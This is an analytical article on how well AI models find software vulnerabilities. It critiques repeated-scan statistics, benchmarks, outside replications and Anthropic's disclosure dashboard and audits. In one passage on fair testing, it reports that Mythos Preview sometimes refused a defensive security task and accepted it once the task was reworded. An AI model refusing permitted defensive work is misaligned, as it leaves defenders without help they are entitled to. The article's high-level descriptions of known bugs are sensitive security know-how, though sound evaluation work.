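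When no such oracle exists, a team can ask the model to check its own findings before anyone else sees them. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this in every scan, then reviewed 1,232 reports that the models had rejected. They judged 680 to be real, 541 false and 11 uncertain. Many of the 680 duplicated a finding that the model had kept elsewhere in the same run, so fewer than 680 real findings were lost. Across all the scans, the models kept 3,979 real findings, including both security flaws and ordinary bugs, and lost 455, or about one in ten.

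### What more runs cannot find

The version of Pillow in the experiment contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, so the researchers could also measure what the scanner missed. A typical scan reported one of the 21, and the ten scans together reported four. More scans could add at most one, because the other 16 never reached the model. The rules had failed to flag 14 of them, and the filter had removed two.

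This ceiling can't be seen in the scanner's own output. By the usual estimate based on repeated findings, the ten scans had found about 80% of what the scanner could report, but they had found only 19% of the known vulnerabilities. Both figures can be right because the first covers only the places that the rules pass on to the model.

Models fail to find some bugs even when they have all the code. In the WordPress test, none of the six models found the vulnerability in the Responsive Lightbox plugin in 90 combined attempts. In the kernel experiment, every attempt failed on 36 of the 100 bugs. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, were especially difficult. They made up 24 of the 100 bugs but 17 of the 44 failures in the first run.

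Running a cheap model several times can be better value than running an expensive one once, provided the cheap model is capable of finding the bugs. Brown and colleagues found this with programming problems. On the Pillow code, a scan with gpt-5-mini cost about $161 and a scan with GPT-5.5 about $900, and both produced similar numbers of findings. Five gpt-5-mini scans would therefore cost less than one GPT-5.5 scan, and on average five found 86% of everything that all ten gpt-5-mini scans found. Together, the ten scans included at least 97% of what GPT-5.5 reported. However, the scanner had already chosen where to look, so these results don't show that gpt-5-mini would do as well if it had to search the code by itself.

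A single gpt-5-mini scan reported 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, and two gpt-5-mini scans overlapped by 79%. On this task, switching models changed the list of findings about as much as running the same model again.

### Counting a bug as found if any of three runs finds it

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) presents a benchmark that uses repeated runs differently. It concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so a tool like AddressSanitizer usually can't detect them.

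The benchmark contains 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nine are from the database software SQLite, and the others are from libraries that handle images or compress data. The model receives the old, unpatched code and submits inputs that it expects to trigger a bug. Anthropic then runs each input on both the old version and the patched one. If the two versions produce different results, the model has rediscovered the bug. This is a good way to check for known bugs, but someone searching for a new bug has no patched version to compare against.

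Anthropic tested four ways of using Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 bugs. When the model had only the source code, it found 11 by plain code review and eight by reasoning through an informal proof that the code was correct. The other two methods, which combined the model with traditional testing tools, found none. When Anthropic also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, the model found all 21 with the proof method and 20 with code review. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the code was meant to do.

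Each method had three runs per bug, and Anthropic counted the bug as found if any of them succeeded. The scores are pass@3 results, so they give only a range for the per-run success rate. Code review with Mythos 5 found 11 bugs, which means it succeeded in 17% of runs if it found each of them only once and 52% if it found each of them all three times. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, which found 15 bugs by the same method, the range is 24% to 71%. The ranges overlap, so based on these scores alone, either model could have the higher per-run success rate.

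The benchmark is also small. Suppose Mythos 5.2 found the same 11 bugs as Mythos 5 and four more. If either model had been equally likely to be the only one to find each of those four, Mythos 5.2 would find all four by chance one time in sixteen. The gap from older models is much clearer, since Claude Opus 4.5 found five bugs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one.

A model could also submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, which Anthropic scored only after the run ended. Hundreds of useless inputs wouldn't lower its score, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Lucky guesses probably contributed little, because the method based on fuzzing found no bugs without the extra information and only one with it.

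Counting one success in three attempts as finding the vulnerability can even reverse a ranking, as the WordPress results of Neef and colleagues show. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the vulnerability in 48% of its attempts and got the same outcome in all three repeats for 19 of the 20 combinations. If one success in three were enough, its score would rise only to 50%. Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in 35% of its attempts, but its outcomes varied in ten of the 20 combinations, so its score would rise to between 55% and 65%, ahead of Gemini.

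CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, repeats each setting five times and reports success rates for both one attempt and five, as Galea Curmi and Wilde point out.

Running a scan again doesn't show whether a model found a bug by analysing the code or by remembering a published report. To check for memory, Anthropic asked each of the nine models in its comparison about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. This would catch a model that can describe a bug from memory, but it could miss one that recognises the bug only when it sees the code. Comparing bugs from before and after a model's training cutoff avoids that problem. In the first kernel run of *Patch-to-PoC*, the model reproduced 59% of the bugs fixed before its cutoff and 52% of those fixed later, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

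## Whether outsiders could find the same bugs with other models

Repeated scans measure how consistently one model finds bugs. Showing that Mythos Preview is far ahead of other models also requires giving those models the same task and the same effort. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so outside researchers used publicly available models to look for the published bugs it had found. Their results depended heavily on how much of the code they showed the models.

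### Small models, given the right function

The best-known attempt came from AISLE, a company that finds and fixes vulnerabilities with AI. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes tests of eight small or cheap models on two of the bugs.

The FreeBSD flaw is in a function that copies network data into a 128-byte block of memory with only 96 bytes free, without checking the data's length. In a single request without tools, Fort gave each model the function, explained that it handles network data, and asked for a security assessment. All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, costs $0.11 per million tokens.

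The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. TCP numbers the data it sends, and the numbers eventually wrap around to zero. An attacker can choose a number so far outside the expected range that the comparison goes wrong and two contradictory checks both pass, causing a crash. Fort's prompts often included hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound. GPT-OSS-120b's answer covered the whole flaw, and Kimi K2's covered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified this code as secure.

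After publication, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the patched FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the function. The models found the bug in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but three correct runs on the patched code are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 63%.

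At those rates, a warning from one of these models is very weak evidence of a bug. If a program had 1,000 functions and one contained such a bug, the models would flag the faulty function and about 666 of the others. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because a patched function looks much more like a vulnerable one than ordinary code does.

Fort acknowledged most of this. He described the results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and said the false alarms showed why a good scaffold matters. Schneier and Lie left out these conditions when they wrote on Schneier on Security that AISLE had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller models. Fort had tested only two bugs, and most of the models failed to explain one of them. Schneier and Lie also cited the false alarms on patched code when they asked for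 Mythos Preview's error rate, but results from much smaller models don't indicate what that rate would be.

### Frontier models, given the whole file

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested models on the same two bugs but gave them less help. It used three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). For each bug, Semgrep ran each model eight times on the whole file with a prompt to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the faulty function. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was the right flaw, even if it explained only part of it.

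| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

DeepSeek's results are uncertain. In one OpenBSD run, it described the flaw but then concluded that the code was safe. All eight of DeepSeek's FreeBSD function runs are counted as misses or empty answers in Semgrep's text, but four get credit in the run-by-run list.

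In total, the models were at least partly right in 3 of 80 runs on whole files and 67 of 80 on single functions. Semgrep reported that no model correctly found either bug in the whole files, which is accurate under its scoring. An answer earned full marks for the FreeBSD flaw only if it included the size limit on the credentials or the resulting 304-byte overflow, and no model earned full marks on the isolated function either. Most of the function-only runs on FreeBSD would count as successes by AISLE's looser standard, so the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest.

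The OpenBSD runs also show that Fort's hint to consider wraparound could have helped a lot, because it pointed to the part of the flaw that models were most likely to miss. Semgrep scored three parts of the flaw separately, and even with the function isolated, the models mentioned what appears to be the wraparound part in only 4 of 40 runs.

### What hindsight leaves out

Testing a model on code chosen because it contains a known bug creates a selection effect. The model doesn't have to search, which in FreeBSD would mean deciding where to look among roughly 35,000 kernel files. The test also hides most of the false alarms, because a model that sees only the faulty function can't raise any about other code. Semgrep compares these tests to those of vendors who rushed to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, after it was widely known. Even Semgrep's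 own whole-file test started from the right file and told the model that it contained a vulnerability.

Choosing test bugs in hindsight can also favour Mythos Preview. Suppose two equally good models each find a random 30% of the bugs in a program. If both are then scored on the bugs the first model found, the first gets 100% by definition and the second gets about 30%. Semgrep and AISLE both used bugs that Anthropic had published because Mythos Preview found them, so another model's failure on those bugs doesn't show that it finds fewer bugs overall than Mythos Preview.

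Eight failed runs also don't rule out that Opus 4.6 can find the OpenBSD bug. Its success rate on that file could be as high as 31%, and it could still plausibly miss eight times. At a success rate of 5%, a set of eight runs would miss the bug about two times out of three, but a hundred runs would almost certainly find it. Anthropic's own campaign on OpenBSD took about a thousand runs. Neither AISLE nor Semgrep tested Mythos Preview, so its success rate on their tasks is unknown.

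The scaffold can also change the result. Vidoc Security reported that public models could reproduce, or at least make progress on, several of the published bugs. According to a summary, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, Vidoc's workflow splits files into sections and has the model examine one at a time. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw this way in all three runs, but in none of the eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. If its chance of success were the same in both tests, all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs only once in 165 times. The summary is secondhand and the two tests may have been scored differently, but Semgrep's result is better read as a failure of the model with one short prompt than as a limit on what the model can do.

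### A cheap scan of the whole kernel

Fort responded to the criticism about isolated code by building a scanner that reads every file. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner's three stages. First, a cheap model writes a security briefing on the file. In a second request, a model looks for bugs using worked examples. In further requests, a model tries to reject each finding, searching the rest of the code where necessary.

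Fort first tested the scanner on the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, running six models three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the patched file in only 1 of 18. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three of its runs, compared with two partial successes in eight runs with Semgrep's prompt. However, Fort counted a run on the patched file as correct if it reported nothing related to this flaw, so the score leaves out any other false alarms.

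Fort also tested the scanner on an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE had found earlier. He had 15 to choose from and picked the one the models detected most reliably. Detection rates for that bug ranged from one run in three to all three, but they are weak evidence of how well the models would detect the other 14. He wrote that the scanner would probably miss many of them, and he did not report testing it on the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

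The scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel is better evidence, because nobody told the model where to look. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, read about 35,000 files in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort and his colleagues reviewed only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several to FreeBSD. The maintainer of its file-sharing code confirmed at least one bug and prepared a fix. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating a 26-year-old memory error.

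This shows that a small model can find real, unknown bugs in a large and well-studied program. It doesn't show how many, since nobody checked most of the findings. Fort puts the model's cost for the whole weekend's work at under $100, which excludes the time people spent on review. He contrasts this with a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's work on the FreeBSD flaw. But Carlini and colleagues published no cost for FreeBSD, and their total for OpenBSD was under $20,000.

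A security trainer outside AISLE, who writes as clearbluejar, later repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. In *System Over Model, Tested*, he ran the same scanner on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using two open models. Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived the automatic checks. He read all 30 against the source code and judged one to be a real defect, but it wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings survived. That model had found the FreeBSD flaw, but the scanner dropped it because the model rated it "uncertain" in two of three rounds of checking.

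When clearbluejar ran Gemma again on the flawed file, the model found the flaw in all 17 runs, so its first miss was bad luck. GPT-OSS-20b's finding was confirmed in 11 of 14 repeated checks. Someone who saw only the first results would wrongly conclude that both models lacked the ability.

The false alarms were harder to get rid of. Gemma had 30 surviving findings from about 50 files, or more than one for every two files, whereas "hundreds" from 35,000 files is fewer than one for every 35. The networking code may contain more suspicious-looking places, and the models were different, so the rate of false alarms in one scan is a poor guide to the rate in another. clearbluejar added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach each bug, which cut Gemma's list from 30 to five. It also kept the FreeBSD flaw when he supplied it separately. He designed the step after seeing those 30 findings,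 so it may work less well on new ones.

### AISLE's record of new vulnerabilities

AISLE's main reply to sceptics is that its system finds bugs that Mythos Preview has missed. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts more than 200 CVEs. Three were in FreeBSD, where Anthropic also had three in the same period. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the maintainers credited AISLE with five CVEs and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) adds six low-severity flaws in the data-transfer tool curl.

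These results are stronger evidence than the tests on isolated functions, because they come from real searches and the maintainers decided which reports counted. They refute any claim that only Mythos Preview can find serious old bugs in heavily tested software. They don't show that AISLE's system searches better. Fort doesn't report how many runs either company made or how much it spent on each project, and he can't know how much of OpenSSL Anthropic searched. Two searchers who each find only some of the bugs will usually each find some that the other missed. If Anthropic had searched second, it might have had the longer list of new finds.

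CVE counts also depend on how a project groups its bugs, and they leave out bugs still under embargo. Fort acknowledges the embargo and doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. He argues that exploits matter less to defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws.

AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort says matters more than the model, and its site offers readers a paid audit of their code below his account of the curl results. The AI company Cohere acquired AISLE in November 2026. Semgrep also has an interest in its recommendation that teams use conventional tools to pick out suspicious code before a model examines it, and it admits that this conclusion was "not unwelcome".

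### Assessments from people with access

Companies in Project Glasswing could run Mythos Preview alongside other models, which neither AISLE nor Semgrep did. The most detailed comparison comes from XBOW, a company that tests the security of live websites. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-source applications frozen at versions with known vulnerabilities. A model can take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it demonstrates a working attack.

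Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. The gap to GPT-5.5 was smaller. Mythos Preview was the most precise model for a given number of output tokens, but it was no longer the best once XBOW adjusted for estimated running costs. Ziegler concluded that paying for a longer run of GPT-5.5 is often the better choice.

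The ranking therefore depended on the definition of equal effort. XBOW assumed that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token as an Opus model, so one Mythos Preview run would cost as much as five Opus runs that each used the same number of tokens. Five runs help a lot if Opus misses bugs at random, but very little if it misses the same ones every time. XBOW makes its money from the scaffold around the model, so it has a reason to stress that no model is enough by itself.

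Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Mythos Preview to scan more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Other leading models run in the same scaffold found "a fair number" of the same bugs, though Cloudflare doesn't say how many. They usually stopped after describing a bug, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several into a working attack. Cloudflare's engineers had used Mythos Preview to adapt the scaffold to that model's strengths, so the comparison wasn't equal even though every model used the same scaffold.

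Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the company reports a false positive rate of about 30%, which fell as it gave the models more information about its products. It used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the 30% isn't broken down by model, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than the others. The figure can still help a team plan how much review it will need.

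Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

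Most of those benchmarks test exploit-building. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that could still separate the best models. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at this task, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. Cloudflare's experience fits the conclusion about Mythos Preview's advantage. The conclusion about earlier models relies partly on AISLE's tests with isolated code and on curl, where Mythos Preview found little after other AI tools had already searched. Both are weak evidence of what earlier models could find in code that nobody had already searched.

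### A fair test

A fair comparison would use vulnerabilities that became public only after every model's training had ended. Each model would receive the whole unpatched program, with no hint about which file contained the bug or what type of bug it was. The testers would choose the bugs without considering whether any of the models had found them.

All the models would use the same scaffold and spending limit. Since a scaffold can suit one model better than another, the testers should also let each model's developer adapt it using a separate set of practice bugs, and publish the results for both the original and adapted scaffolds. They should report success at several budgets, in tokens and in dollars, because the best model for $10 may not be the best for $1,000.

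Each model would also search the patched version, with a prompt that doesn't mention the patch. If it reports the same flaw there, it hasn't identified what made the original code vulnerable. This control detects only false alarms about the known bug, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the other reports without knowing which model wrote them.

Every run would count, including those that ended in an empty answer or a refusal. The testers should list refusals separately, because Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview sometimes refused a task and then accepted it when someone reworded it. A refusal hinders a defender, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have found the bug.

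The test would need several hundred bugs. If one model finds 30% of them and another finds 40%, with one run per bug, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points with 100 bugs and 3.4 with 400. The ten-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 bugs but fairly clear with 400.

Several existing tests meet some of these conditions. In SCONE-Bench, which Epoch AI includes in its index, models try to find and exploit flaws in 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

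| Test | What makes it useful | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's web benchmark | Models from different developers, with results by actions, tokens and cost | Private, uses known bugs, doesn't score false alarms |
| Anthropic's 7,000 entry points | Same targets for each model, with failures counted | Private, no costs, mostly detects crashes |
| Anthropic's logic-bug benchmark | Source code without hints, checked against patched versions | Only 21 bugs, all public, no penalty for false alarms |
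| Echo's three-model scan | Same scaffold and current code for three developers' models | One run per project, unequal costs, total number of bugs unknown |
| SCONE-Bench | Models must find the flaw themselves | Attackers had already used the flaws, and a model passes if any of eight attempts succeeds |
| CyberGym | 1,507 bugs, checked against patched versions | Gives the model a description of each bug |

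XBOW's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison of models because it varies the budget and includes models from competing developers. However, its vulnerabilities were already known, and outsiders can't rerun it. CyberGym is public and much larger, and removing its vulnerability descriptions would make it test whether models can find bugs. Testers would also have to replace its historical bugs with newer ones.

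## What maintainers and auditors made of the reported findings

When a model reports a vulnerability in real software, the maintainers have to decide whether it is one, how serious it is and whether to fix it, whereas a benchmark ends once the answers are scored. Anthropic publishes running totals for these steps, so outsiders can see what happened to its candidate vulnerabilities, at least in open-source projects.

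### From candidate to patch

Anthropic last updated its dashboard on 2 November 2026. The table compares those totals with the ones from 22 May, when the dashboard opened.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
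| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the firms reviewed another 4,476 candidates, raising the share they had checked from 8% to 17%. But the models produced 14,947 new candidates in the same period, so the number waiting for review rose from 21,119 to 31,590.

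Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, Anthropic sent 3,225 (63%) directly, without the firms checking them first, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It warns that these may contain false positives. The 94.2% therefore doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had gone on to maintainers. Anthropic attributes part of this gap to limited capacity, and some of the other unsent findings are probably bugs that somebody had already reported.

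The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reports and less than 2% of the candidates. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a missing patch may mean that the maintainer rejected the report, hasn't read it or is still working on a fix. An acknowledgement shows only that the maintainer replied. The share of reports with a reply fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with the model and gave 281 as the number that had received reports. In May, Help Net Security mistakenly reported 281 as the number scanned. Dividing the candidates by 281 gives an average of 82 per project, but the average across all scanned projects was at most 23.

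### What the 94.2% counts

The 94.2% figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, because Anthropic relies on the firms' verdicts and often doesn't learn the maintainer's view until later. Anthropic also accepts that a firm's verdict may sometimes err in either direction.

So the rate counts every genuine flaw the model described, even if it wasn't new to the maintainer or worth fixing. A smaller test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives an idea of how common such findings are. The free service, launched in October, scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers first checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version. They judged one invalid and 11 genuine but duplicates, and the other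 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The true positive rate was 99% by the dashboard's definition, but only 88% of the findings were worth reporting.

The firms also reviewed mostly severe candidates rather than a random sample. Mythos Preview had rated 92% of the candidates reviewed by May as high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. This selection could have raised or lowered the share that the firms confirmed. Severe candidates may be easier to confirm because more of them come with a working exploit, but this group will also include any findings the model exaggerated.

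A rough check of Anthropic's May figures gives no sign that lower-rated candidates are less likely to be real bugs. Anthropic reported that 1,587 of the 1,752 reviewed candidates rated high or critical were real, or 90.6%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 148 reviewed candidates with lower ratings, of which 139 were real, or 94%. The subtraction is approximate because Anthropic checked a few of the 1,752 itself. The 148 were also not a random sample.

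### How many of all the candidates are real

No outside firm has checked 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates. If none of those are real, the total number of real candidates is 6,009, or 15.8%. If all of them are real, it is 37,599, or 99.0%. Both extremes are implausible, but choosing a number between them requires a guess about the unchecked candidates. If half of them are real, for instance, the overall share is 57%.

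These limits depend on the firms' verdicts being correct and on Anthropic's definition of "real." They also apply to candidates, several of which may describe the same bug.

A random sample would narrow the range quickly. If the firms drew 400 of the unreviewed candidates at random and judged 320 of them real, the 95% interval for the share of unreviewed candidates that are real would be about 76% to 84%. Including the candidates already reviewed, the range for all 37,966 would be 79% to 86%. With a sample of 100, 80 of them real, the range for the full set would still be 75% to 88%.

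Reviewing a sample of 400 candidates would take the firms about two weeks, since they reviewed about 190 a week between May and November. They would have to reach a verdict on every candidate in the sample, though. If they set aside 40 as too difficult, those 40 could all be real or all be false, which would add ten percentage points of uncertainty about the share of unreviewed candidates that are real. The same sample could also show how many candidates are duplicates and how many are serious, which matter at least as much to a maintainer.

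### Why the severity figures disagree

Three comparisons of Claude's severity ratings with human ones look as though they show a steep decline.

| Date | Who gave the human rating | Findings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Reviewers working with Anthropic | 198 reports | Exactly the same rating in 89% |
| May 2026 | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
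| September 2026 | Maintainers | Findings with ratings from both Claude and the maintainer | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |

The September comparison comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and on which ones attackers are using.

The three results measure different things. The 62.4% figure counts 165 candidates that weren't real as failures. Of the 1,587 real ones, the reviewers kept 1,094 (69%) at high or critical. Put in the same form, Garrity's two percentages mean that the maintainers agreed with between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The upper figure is correct if Claude gave a high or critical rating to everything that the maintainers did, and the lower if the two overlapped as little as the totals allow. The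 maintainers were therefore stricter than the firms, but the gap is smaller than comparing 89% with 51.3% suggests.

Maintainers have good reasons to be stricter. They know which features people use and which inputs an attacker can control, while a firm covering hundreds of projects has to rely more on the code and the report. The maintainers' ratings are also a selected sample, because they usually come from published advisories, and maintainers don't publish advisories for reports they reject. Including the rejected reports would probably widen the disagreement. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings with both ratings, so the percentages may be less precise than they look.

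He complains that Anthropic publishes the ratings without the CVSS metrics behind them, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the machine. Those metrics would help outsiders see whether Claude misunderstood the bug or only assumed a more dangerous setting than the maintainer did.

The fall from April to May is harder to explain by differing definitions, because exact agreement on severity is a stricter test than whether a bug stays high or critical. If 89% of the ratings for the 1,752 candidates had been exactly right, at least 89% of the candidates would have stayed high or critical. Chance can't account for the difference either. The choice of bugs may explain it, since the April reviewers had received the highest-severity ones, which are probably the clearest and easiest to agree on.

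Carlini and colleagues had used the 89% rate to project how many severe vulnerabilities remained. In May, Mythos Preview had 6,202 candidates rated high or critical. At 89%, about 5,500 of them would deserve that rating. Anthropic used the newer rate, which came from a larger sample, and projected nearly 3,900, almost a third fewer. The new projection still assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of the unreviewed candidates deserve the rating, to 5,544, if all of them do.

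### VulnCheck's audits

Garrity has checked Anthropic's dashboard several times against its ledger, the public list of hashes that stand for findings until Anthropic can publish them. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported 27 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had made famous in April was missing. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 were due within a month.

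Some of these problems arose because Anthropic had not updated the ledger since launching it nearly three weeks earlier. The FreeBSD flaw has since appeared on the dashboard. But in September, Garrity again found that the numbers didn't match, with 202 fixed entries in the ledger and 421 patched findings on the dashboard. He also identified 18 cases in which the model had found a real flaw but Anthropic reported it after the maintainer had released a patch, too late to help anyone.

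The harshest audit, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 fixed entries in November, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) repeated the 217 as the number of vulnerabilities "publicly fixed".

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Garrity counted 4,866 ledger entries as reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. With the 217 marked as fixed, that makes 5,083 reports, almost exactly the 5,087 on the dashboard. Since the totals nearly agree, the gap between 217 and 629 must come from about 412 patched findings that the ledger still labels "disclosed". That would make sense if Anthropic changes the label only when it publishes a finding, because it generally waits some weeks after a patch to publish. It doesn't state this rule, however, and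 a reader who sees "fixed" and "disclosed" will assume that the second group is unfixed.

By the dashboard's count, patches rose by 208 between the September and November audits, so it isn't true that fixes had almost stopped. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared the audit with Anthropic's figures and concluded that some of the criticism is valid, but some rests on an interpretation the figures don't support.

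By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, while its true positive rate had gone up. VulnCheck asked how the rate accounts for these entries. In the worst case, if all 1,654 duplicates had passed through the outside firms and counted as valid, the 6,009 confirmed findings would contain only 4,355 different bugs, or 68% of the candidates reviewed.

Anthropic's account of its corrections suggests that the effect was much smaller. Anthropic says three totals fell in the November update because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, and it had withdrawn some others. One of these totals, the number of reports sent without outside review, was nearly 5,000 in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and 3,225 by 2 November. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates, so most of the duplicates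 probably came from reports that the firms never saw. They would barely affect the 94.2%.

If that is right, it is worse for maintainers, because about a third of the unchecked reports repeated another report, and a recipient may have read both.

Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding is a false alarm, but also if it duplicates a known issue or if an edit to its details gives it a new hash. Infosecurity Magazine described the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as "validated", which was wrong because no outside firm had checked most of them.

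VulnCheck's other headline numbers are weaker evidence about the quality of the findings. It traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of the vulnerabilities. Attacks would be rare whether the disclosure programme was successful or useless. VulnCheck also sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use, and its September and June audits end with an advertisement for it. This doesn't make its counts wrong, and anyone can check most of them. Garrity also writes that AI tools are extremely useful for finding vulnerabilities.

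The audits can't cover most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic claims for Project Glasswing. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software by October. The larger number comes from a survey of some of the partners, who search their own products. Outsiders can follow only the open-source findings, about 4% of the combined total.

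### Embargoes and slow patches

Anthropic has responded to complaints about missing detail by saying that the embargo protects users who haven't yet installed a patch. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of bugs, but not totals such as the number of runs or rejected reports, which wouldn't help an attacker.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix bugs without publishing an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had told Anthropic they lacked capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code with Anthropic's commercial tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

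In May, the 90-day window explained why many reports were still unpatched, but it explains less now, because it had closed by 20 August for all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those reports, they would cover only 39%. The true share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic has since removed many of the early reports as duplicates.

Anthropic also said that a high or critical bug takes two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. An average over patched bugs favors quick fixes because it leaves out the bugs still waiting. To estimate how long a patch takes, Anthropic would have to include the unpatched bugs and how long each had been waiting.

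Human review is the other bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives this as a reason for OSS Scanner, which shifts the review work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers.

### Two scans of curl

The maintainers of curl have published the fullest account of this work. In May 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described their first report from Mythos Preview in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He never got direct access to the model, so someone else ran it for him on curl's 178,000 lines of code.

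The report contained five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed other bugs that were not labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs in all, with "barely any false positives".

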